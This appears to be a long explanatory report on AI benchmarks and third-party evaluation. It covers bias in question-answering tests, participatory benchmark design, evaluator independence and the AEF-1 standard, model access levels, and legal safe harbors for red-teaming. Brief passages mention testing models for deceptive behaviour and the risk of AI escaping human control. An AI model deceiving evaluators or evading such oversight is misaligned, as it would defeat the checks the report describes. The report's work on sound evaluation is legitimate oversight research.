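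Orr and Kang argue that AI research has come to resemble a sport in which everyone competes for rank under rules they take for granted. This helps explain why a flawed test can survive years of criticism, since a team that abandons the test can no longer show that it has beaten its rivals. Orr and Kang examine only three episodes, chosen because each marked a turning point, so their study cannot show how often this happens.

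### Injustice without a wrongdoer

*The Benchmark Trap*, by Jason Branford of the University of Hamburg and Angelie Kraft of the Weizenbaum Institute, goes further and calls the present arrangement unjust. It builds on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished two forms of injustice. Domination excludes people from decisions that govern their lives. In oppression, social arrangements prevent people from developing their abilities and expressing themselves. Young described five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four in benchmarking, leaving aside the fifth, violence.

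Exploitation, in Young's sense, is a regular transfer of the benefits of one group's work to another. Researchers in many places work to raise scores on the same prominent benchmarks. A university group may discover a technique that adds a point or two, but a company with enormous computing power and millions of customers is better placed to profit from it. Branford and Kraft object that the organizations that gain most from this work also have the most influence over which tests count, and so over what everyone else works on. They do not necessarily object to the work itself.

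Marginalization shuts people out of useful participation. Competing on the leading benchmarks takes computing power that many universities lack, and researchers who work on less widely used languages get little recognition because the best-known tests don't cover them. Branford and Kraft call the claim that some research is simply expensive a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the field has defined progress by tests that reward expensive work.

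Powerlessness means taking part in something without authority over its terms. Data workers grade answers according to a client's instructions, and users have to trust scores because they cannot inspect the tests. Branford and Kraft extend the idea to highly qualified researchers. They concede that anyone may publish a benchmark, but argue that it has influence only if the field adopts it, and that a researcher who refuses to compete on the accepted benchmarks may suffer professionally.

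Cultural imperialism means treating one group's outlook as the neutral standard. An example is the use of Perspective, a software service that rates how toxic text is. Researchers used it to score a popular benchmark, others built that benchmark into larger evaluations of responsible AI, and people began to treat one debatable idea of toxicity as fact.

All this can happen while everyone behaves decently. A doctoral student uses the standard benchmark because reviewers expect it, and reviewers expect it because it allows comparison. A company cites it because customers recognize the name. Together, these reasonable choices keep the benchmark in place. Young called harm that arises in this way structural injustice.

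The philosopher Maeve McKeown has since divided structural injustice into three kinds, and the kind affects who should act. Pure injustice results from acceptable conduct, and nobody is in a position to change it. Avoidable injustice is the kind that powerful agents could change but don't, as when a rich state tolerates homelessness. Deliberate injustice is the kind that powerful agents keep going for their own gain, as when corporations lobby to hold down garment workers' wages. Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in the avoidable class because nobody designed it to do harm, but the harms are now foreseeable and the large AI companies have the means to reduce them. They therefore assign those companies a larger share of the responsibility, without accusing them of imposing the system.

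### Which steps rest on evidence

The argument is strongest on what the tests contain. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 widely used tests of question answering and reading. (Angelie Kraft is an author of both works.) All but one of the tests were in English only, and that one was translated from an English test. Twenty-nine of the 30 had used people to write, label or check the material, but 17 of those papers didn't say who these people were, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity. The few papers that gave a country or region named the United States, Canada or North America. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote 13 of the papers.

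For 20 of the datasets, Kraft and colleagues also matched the people, places and events in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up details such as gender, religion and location. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the location names were the United States and 9% the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, 31% were the United States and 15% the United Kingdom, followed by Brazil and Japan at 4% each. Across all kinds of test, most of the coordinates were in North America and Western Europe. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets that mentioned religion often enough to count. Few women appear in the reading test DROP, partly because its questions are about history articles and summaries of American football games.

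Wikidata covers some parts of the world better than others, so this method may have missed people and places that the questions mention. The selection also dates from September 2024, and developers have since moved on to newer tests. But the gap in languages, which matters most to the hospital, does not depend on Wikidata.

Branford and Kraft give less support for their next claim, that biased tests lead to biased models. They reason that gathering training data from neglected regions costs money and earns nothing if no prominent benchmark rewards it. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect, and developers have other motives, such as winning customers in India. It would help to know whether developers improved their models in a neglected language after a prominent test of it appeared. It is also unclear whether a narrow group of authors causes narrow content, which Kraft and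 colleagues could not test because the papers included too little information about the people involved.

The figures from Baack and colleagues weaken the claim that benchmarks compel everyone to pursue the same goals, at least among leading developers. If most of the benchmarks are each used by only one developer, large companies are hardly bound by a common standard and can choose which benchmarks to report. But this also strengthens the claim that the injustice is avoidable, since companies that choose so freely could also choose to report results in more languages.

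More data could not settle whether any of this counts as oppression. The word fits an underpaid data worker better than a well-paid researcher who cannot change the field's priorities. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that applying Young's idea of powerlessness to researchers stretches it, because the people Young called powerless lacked professional standing. A reader who rejects the word "oppression" can still accept the narrower complaint that patients whose languages the tests don't cover face a risk they did not choose, and that the companies that could reduce this risk have had adequate warning.

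### The case for shared tests and expert authors

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concedes the main criticisms of benchmarks, including bias and the advantage they give large companies. But it points out that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on public tests.

An unknown laboratory can prove itself on a public test. The essay recalls the news that "David beat Goliath on reasoning benchmarks" and shook the world's stock markets, presumably a reference to the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Without widely recognized tests, DeepSeek would have had to ask people to take its word. Abolishing shared tests could leave buyers relying on reputation, which favors famous companies even more. In the invented hospital's case, a small developer whose chatbot was excellent in the patients'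 other languages would need a common test to show it. The DeepSeek example is limited, however, because the company already had the money and computing power to train a leading model, and a public test doesn't help a laboratory that lacks them.

The essay also argues that a test with odd content can still identify the better system. In image recognition, models that did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generally did well elsewhere. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, called ImageNot, retrained the main types of model on it and got the same ranking. By analogy, a test full of American place names might rank language models much as a test full of Indian ones would.

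But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay itself gives reasons to doubt that this stability extends to language models. Some models were trained on more material resembling the test than others, which can raise their scores. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Even in image recognition, the rankings carried over but the accuracy figures did not. A hospital needs to know how often a chatbot gives its patients bad advice, which a correct ranking would not show.

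One can also argue that authors' knowledge matters more than their backgrounds. Biomedical experts at European universities, hospitals and research institutes wrote BioASQ, one of the tests in the study by Kraft and colleagues. Whether two drugs are dangerous together does not depend on the nationality of the person who asks, and a representative panel of patients could approve a dangerous answer. This is a good reason to let experts decide which answers are correct, but a weaker reason to let them choose all the questions, because doctors do not necessarily know what patients ask at home or whether they understand the reply.

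### What the remedies change and what they cost

Most calls for public participation want the public to help set the criteria, not just take part in tests. *MonitrLLM* (2026) argues that people whose conversations end up in evaluation datasets have little influence over which questions researchers ask, what counts as success or how the findings are reported back to them. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities define success.

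Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, tried something like this for health chatbots in India. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed five civil-society organizations that work on health, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions on the topics that came up. The speakers wrote 810 questions, many of which an examiner would be unlikely to think of. One asked what to do when the older women at home want a newborn breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Another asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue.

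Participation also changed the result. Local raters preferred answers from the model Qwen3, while GPT-4o, which the researchers tried as an automatic judge, gave higher scores to those from another model, Sarvam-M. The human and automatic scores for individual answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The work took training, written guidance and individual coaching, and the organizations gave their time unpaid. The researchers had to leave out another 780 questions that workers had adapted from a real chatbot's records, because many made little sense outside the original conversations. The examples in the instructions also unintentionally influenced what workers wrote, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. The writers were all 36 or younger and used chatbots regularly, so they did not represent all patients.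 Workers also found it hard to rate the accuracy of answers, and Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts should do that part.

The researchers also made the final decisions. One organization favored reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references, and the researchers combined these views into one set of criteria. The organizations had stressed that a chatbot should first ask for missing details, which were a major problem in Bean and colleagues' British study. Although the organizations helped design the test, this request did not become one of the four criteria because the test consisted of single questions and answers.

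Participants can supply preferences that no expert could. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), blind participants helped write criteria for pictures of electronic braille notetakers. Real devices come with either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, so a picture of either is accurate, but the participants consistently wanted the braille keyboard. Other schemes give participants much less influence. Branford and Kraft repeat a warning that companies may call public voting sites democratic while using the votes, which cost them nothing, to improve their own products.

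Relying on domain experts produces hard tests that specialists can defend. GPQA used writers with at least a doctorate, and its Diamond version became one of the few benchmarks that many developers report. But this approach limited its breadth. GPQA does not claim that its questions represent those that arise in scientific practice, and it notes that its writers tended to call scientists "he". Expert time is also scarce. Hamna and colleagues decided against writing model answers to their Indian health questions, partly because experts would have needed so long to prepare and check them.

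Public institutes can help people who lack the time and skill to work out sound methods alone. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* covers automatically scored tests, which usually use existing questions. Much of its advice on validity resembles that of Bean, Kearns and colleagues. *Best Practice* also advises evaluators to survey the available benchmarks, read the items where they can, check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and remember that automation tempts people to measure whatever a machine can easily mark.

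The hospital could use this advice almost as it stands, but the guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and its steps for choosing a test do not include asking the people the test will affect. Its main contribution so far is a common method, and it is too recent to know whether evaluators have changed their practice. Following it takes staff time and computing power, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. The document also points readers to free testing software with many public benchmarks already installed. This saves work, but those benchmarks could become standards simply because they are easy to run, much as happened with Highleyman's punch cards.

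The remaining remedy is to agree on who should develop which tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements:

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | High cost, little help to other test developers |
| A public institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | High cost, effort of coordination |
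| Independent groups with grants | Room to experiment and to repeat one another's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less outside control |

One proposal is to ask first who has the skills, money, and access to the model and to secret information needed to develop a given test. The next step is to favor candidates who are quick and independent enough, and to ask whether a public body could detect a defective test. Under this proposal, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons should go to a public institute, because it might require classified information. For a test of whether a model helps people make better use of published biology, governments could fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

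Thurnherr and colleagues support their proposal with worked examples, not results. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows why the source of funding matters. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems, and OpenAI paid for the work. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that the two organizations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI got a demanding test it could use to advertise o3, but outsiders had less confidence in the score. Requiring public funding, or at least immediate disclosure, would have made the test easier to trust, though public money might have taken longer to arrive.

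The hypothetical hospital group can divide the work in a similar way. Patients and the nurses who answer their calls should suggest questions before anyone writes the test, because a panel that sees only the finished version may not notice what is missing. Doctors should decide which answers are medically acceptable, and patients should judge whether they can understand and follow those answers. If the two groups disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed emergencies, the managers have to decide, because they are answerable for the service. The managers should record their reasons and the objections, and tell the patients who took part which of their requests were turned down.

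## Choosing an evaluator who is free to report bad news

Once the invented hospital group has agreed on its questions and answer key, someone has to ask the chatbot the questions and report the results. The developer knows the product best and might run the test for free, but it would lose a sale if the results were bad. An evaluator with a reason to prefer one result to another has a conflict of interest, which can distort a test even when the evaluator is honest. An evaluator who hopes for a good score may rerun only the disappointing trials, or stop looking for failures as the deadline approaches, and still believe the test was fair.

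Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independence by what evaluators are able to do. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and money. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep the work going. A university group that may publish anything but has lost its access to the model is not independent by this definition, and neither is a well-equipped laboratory that needs permission to publish.

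### Five kinds of evaluator

The hospital could rely on any of five kinds of evaluator. The table describes typical cases, and individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the system best | Complete | The developer's budget | Management decides |
| Paid contractor | Depends on whom it hires | Whatever the contract grants | Fees | Whatever the contract grants |
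| Non-profit evaluator | Often deep, in a few kinds of risk | By invitation | Donations, grants, some fees | Negotiated with the developer |
| Government institute | Technical staff, sometimes secret information | By agreement or by law | Taxes | Limited by official secrecy and policy |
| Uninvited researcher | Varied, including local knowledge | The public product only | Grants, a salary or nothing | Wide, with some legal risk |

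A developer's own team can test unfinished versions and fix what it finds, so no outside evaluator can replace it. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI companies, also expects third-party assessments to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Unlike the developer's team, the hospital's own staff gain nothing from the sale, but they may find it hard to report bad news to managers who have already announced the launch.

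A developer can hire a contractor to bring in outside staff, but the contractor may not want to lose the developer as a client. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a third party that works inside a developer with access like that of its staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but said that neither source exists yet. Accenture still has reason to stay on good terms with the company it is testing, both because Anthropic is paying it and because the two companies already do business together.

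An unpaid evaluator may also lack full control over what it publishes. METR, a non-profit organization that assesses the most capable AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) notes that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. The following month, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a review of one of its risk reports. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they did not change any of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because reviewers know about it as they write and because the public might never hear of a blocked review.

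Government institutes depend less on a developer's goodwill when they have a legal right of access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft European rules would entitle the European Commission to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and to get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. But governments want their countries' AI companies to succeed, and some institutes lack the means to run tests.

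Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published documents do not show it running any model. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but did not control the necessary infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. The sample is small and comes from public documents, which may omit some of the work, but it is enough to show that a public institute may be unable to repeat a test published under its name.

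Uninvited researchers have no contract to lose and can study problems that neither the developer nor the buyer thought to ask about. A nurse who speaks Vietnamese could discover in an evening that a chatbot misunderstands a common way of describing chest pain. But she could test only the released product, which patients might already be using.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, shows how hidden funding can damage a good test even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organization, introduced it in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at the same time. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for their work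 or who would see it.

Critics asked in January 2025 whether OpenAI had seen the questions before taking the test. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and confirmed that the agreement not to train on them was verbal. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership.

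Epoch AI then published a fuller account, explaining that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned. Epoch AI also set aside a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For a later, harder set, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and again withheld some solutions.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders cannot read a verbal agreement, so they cannot tell what it prohibits. A developer could keep a promise not to train on a set of problems and still use them to choose between two versions of a model, which would also raise the score. Withholding some solutions from the developer is a better safeguard because it lets the evaluator look for evidence. If a model does far better on problems whose answers the developer has than on equally hard ones whose answers it lacks, the higher score is suspect.

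Other evaluators now put such protections in writing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help people misuse biology, keeps some of its tasks private and compares models' results on these with results on the tasks it shares. It forbids companies from training on any of its tests and reports only summary figures so that developers cannot target particular questions.

The mathematicians were wronged whether or not the score was accurate. They might have refused the work, or asked for different terms, if they had known that a leading AI company would own the result. If a developer offered to pay for the invented hospital's local test, the hospital could accept the money on written conditions, but it would have to tell the nurses and patients writing the questions about the funding, and it should keep the answer key.

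### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the network, according to its *Governance*. METR, SecureBio and RAND are also founding members.

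AEF-1 first requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the qualities they are testing. As Adan and colleagues describe the standard, evaluators must at least be free to put any query to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. If its access was too limited to judge a risk, SecureBio says so in its report.

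The next requirements are that the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish a policy for handling them. An evaluator can meet these requirements and still take a developer's money. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but refuses any payment that depends on the result. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also permits paid evaluations, though Transluce had carried out none by November 2026. Under the policy, people can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they or their spouse have a significant financial interest in it.

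Evaluators must also have analytic autonomy, meaning they choose the methods, interpret the evidence and write the conclusions. This matters most when a developer disputes a finding. The developer may point out a factual error but may not insist on a milder interpretation.

The remaining requirements cover what evaluators publish. Evaluators must describe their methods and results in enough detail for a reader to interpret them, but may withhold material that is dangerous or commercially secret. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports before publication, but does not let them remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio removes anything from a report before publishing it, it indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions, which readers could not otherwise tell.

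### The letter on embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company sees more than one who only visits, but also depends more on the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, sets out five conditions for such arrangements. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations have signed it.

The signatories want the evaluators to be meaningfully independent. AI companies must not own or govern them, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant business with them. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the same day. Accenture was already a major customer, so it seems to fail the last of these conditions.

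They also want each company to admit several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and to let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. A single evaluator can miss things, and the company can pressure it by threatening to replace it. Anthropic has partly met this condition. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR and SecureBio alongside Accenture.

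The condition on transparency covers the evaluators' methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. The exception for intellectual property could still allow many redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

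The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation when they reach unflattering conclusions. It includes protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that evaluators can be confident will continue. The funding is harder to arrange, because a company that pays evaluators directly can always decline to renew their contract and give another reason.

Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should be able to read documents, use tools, visit offices and talk privately with staff. The private conversations may be the most valuable, since an engineer can mention a failed test that nobody wrote down.

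Several of the signatories work for organizations that would be likely to get this work, so the letter is partly a request for business. But its conditions would also restrict those organizations, and the ban on other significant business with AI companies could cost some evaluators a lot of income. The larger weakness is that no company has to comply. The signatories want such conditions standardized and enforced, and they describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to other outside scrutiny.

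### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would react if an oil company's investors had funded the groups that inspected it.

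People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he answered with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page, and argues that the longer document leaves more gaps.

**Recent jobs and job offers.** One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks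 but answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. In another case, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the earlier job was not mentioned in the checklist.

The wording of the question supports Bak-Coleman, since it covers only current employment. However, the question is part of a broader requirement, which he also quotes, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Job talks are plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator who concealed them would violate the standard even after completing the checklist correctly. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the duty to disclose. It is still worth closing, because busy people fill in what is on the form, and adding a four-year period and a question about job offers would take two lines.

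Disclosure also doesn't settle the harder question of whether someone negotiating for a job should take part at all. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many outsiders would, unless the person's role was minor. METR would lose some expertise by removing that person from the work, but removal would be easier to defend than a note explaining why the job talks did not matter.

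**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 forbids the developer of the tested system to control the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. A competitor could benefit from a harsh report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's ties to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

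Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor when it announced its first embedded assessments in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges this, and also that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. He is right about the gap in the rule, but his example does not quite fit it, because an investment does not necessarily give the investor control. A rule that also banned control by competitors might therefore still permit the arrangement. A rule like the cardiologists', which limits what people with such ties may decide, would be more useful.

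**Donors.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's figures show why this might matter. In 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these numbers, which few organizations do. But under its policy, these percentages include only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so they leave out outside investors and former employees who kept valuable shares.

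The provisions of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman quotes do not close this gap. They cover control by the developer and conflicts the evaluator can disclose, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own, though it could ask the largest ones. It is less clear which way the money would bias a report, since people who grow rich from an AI company and then pay for its critics may sincerely want to hear criticism. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that donors have given up their shares or changed their minds, and answers that he objects to the structure, not to anyone's motives. That answer is fair if the question is whether the public has good reason to trust an evaluator, but it does not show that any donor has changed a result.

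**The hope of future access** is the most serious objection, because disclosure cannot remove the conflict. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to be agreeable now, even if it takes no money and employs nobody who has worked in the industry. METR has described this effect on its own work. In early 2026 it assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve its public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier agreements.

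METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR depends on good relations with companies and that this affected its decisions. METR allowed any company to withdraw partway through without the public knowing. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a company it did not expect to work with again.

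The journals' rules are better than AEF-1 on past employment and competitors, and the Forum could easily copy them. But journals do not have to get their authors into a company's offices. The parts of AEF-1 about access, time and control of the analysis address problems that a one-page disclosure policy would not.

### Why access and independence pull against each other

A researcher who needs nothing from a developer can write whatever the evidence supports, but sees only what every customer sees. An embedded evaluator can read internal documents and question the engineers, but the company decides whether to let that evaluator return. The more useful the access, the more the evaluator stands to lose by offending the company. Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company may also adopt its assumptions about what is normal, even if nobody threatens their access.

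The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not spell out what that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- **AL1, or black-box access:** Evaluators send queries, read the answers and receive minimal information about the model. This might suffice for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
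- **AL2, or grey-box access:** Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it. This might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** Evaluators can inspect all of the model's internal activity, train it further to see what it is capable of, and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

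Charnock and colleagues judge that the three levels correspond to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect evaluators with deeper access to overlook fewer dangerous abilities and to be less likely to report dangers that do not exist.

Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. A short evaluation leaves little time to repeat a strange result or to discover that a fault in the test caused it.

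Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A careless evaluator could leak the model or details of its safety weaknesses, and one who works for several companies might accidentally pass information between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of which files people open, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. These measures protect secrets without giving the company influence over the conclusions, so a company that wants to edit the findings for security reasons should explain why these measures are not enough.

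AL1 would be enough for most of the invented hospital's questions. An evaluator can learn whether the chatbot recognizes a stroke by describing one to it. But the evaluator would need the exact version that patients will use, with the hospital's own instructions and settings, and advance notice of updates. Deeper access would help with questions the evaluator cannot settle from the chatbot's answers alone, such as whether the developer trained the model on the test.

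Access is useful only if it produces evidence that others can use, a distinction that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as the company does and then to share their evidence and conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that sharing evidence matters especially for the danger that AI systems might escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this danger and so no accepted standard against which an evaluator can check a company's claims. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot examine the reasoning or develop better methods. When an evaluator reports only that it saw everything and was satisfied, readers have to trust the evaluator as well as the company.

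Changing who grants access would weaken the conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose their own. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without endangering its next job, although it might become reluctant to displease the clearinghouse. A legal right of entry, as in the draft European rules, would go further, because a developer could not withdraw it.

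### What the law can add

California addressed this subject in two laws in 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, which check AI systems from outside the companies that develop them, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of evaluators. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article carried by News From The States, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls.

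A registry can help a buyer find evaluators and check who they are. It cannot show that an evaluator is independent in a particular case, since that depends on who pays for the test and what the contract allows. Verification organizations have the same problem as Accenture if the companies they check can choose and pay them. A developer could then look for the most lenient organization, whose approval would be more misleading the more official it looked.

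The law could do more to protect researchers who test AI systems without an invitation. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Many terms of service forbid attempts to make a system misbehave, which is what red-teaming involves. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* therefore called for legal protection. One form is a safe harbor, a guarantee that researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules will not be sued or lose their accounts.

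A safe harbor can guard against attackers who pose as researchers by covering only people who avoid other users' data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and report it to the developer before publishing the details. The wait before publishing needs a time limit, or a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by promising to fix it. A company can offer a safe harbor voluntarily, but it can also withdraw it after an embarrassing report. A law would therefore protect researchers better, though neither would let them test a model before its release.

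The invented hospital could provide some of this protection itself. Its contract with the developer could allow outside researchers to test the chatbot under published rules, using accounts that contain no real patient records. Because these researchers would not depend on the hospital for income, they could also report faults its managers would rather not hear about.

### A checklist for buyers

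The hospital's best choice is probably a university group or non-profit organization that it pays itself, with a fixed fee and a written right to publish. The hospital would then be the client, which creates a smaller conflict of interest, so the evaluator should report to the board or a patient-safety committee as well as to the managers who want the chatbot. Before signing, the hospital should ask:

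- Who pays the evaluator, and could the result affect this payment or the next one?
- Has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with either?
- Do the developer, its competitors or the evaluator's main donors have financial ties that could matter?
- Which version of the chatbot will the evaluator test, for how long and with what restrictions?
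- Who will see the questions and answers, and does a written contract forbid the developer to use them for training or for choosing between versions?
- Who can edit, delay or block the report, and will the published version disclose what they changed?
- If the developer withdraws partway through, will the evaluator say so publicly?
- Can the evaluator repeat the test after an update, even if the first report was unfavorable?

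## Treating fairly the people a test relies on

The invented hospital group can negotiate with its evaluator, but many of the people the test depends on never see a contract. A patient's message to a nurse about a rash may become a test item without the patient knowing. A worker in another country may grade the chatbot's reply for whatever pay the contractor offers. What the hospital group owes these people depends on what it takes from them and whether they had a real chance to refuse.

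### Informed consent and ethics review

A person gives informed consent by agreeing to take part in a study after learning what will happen, why, and what could go wrong. They must also be free to refuse or to leave without penalty. Ethics review is a separate safeguard. A committee judges the risks and consent plans before the study begins. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards. Review matters even when everyone consents, because people who need money or a doctor's goodwill may agree to things that nobody should have offered them.

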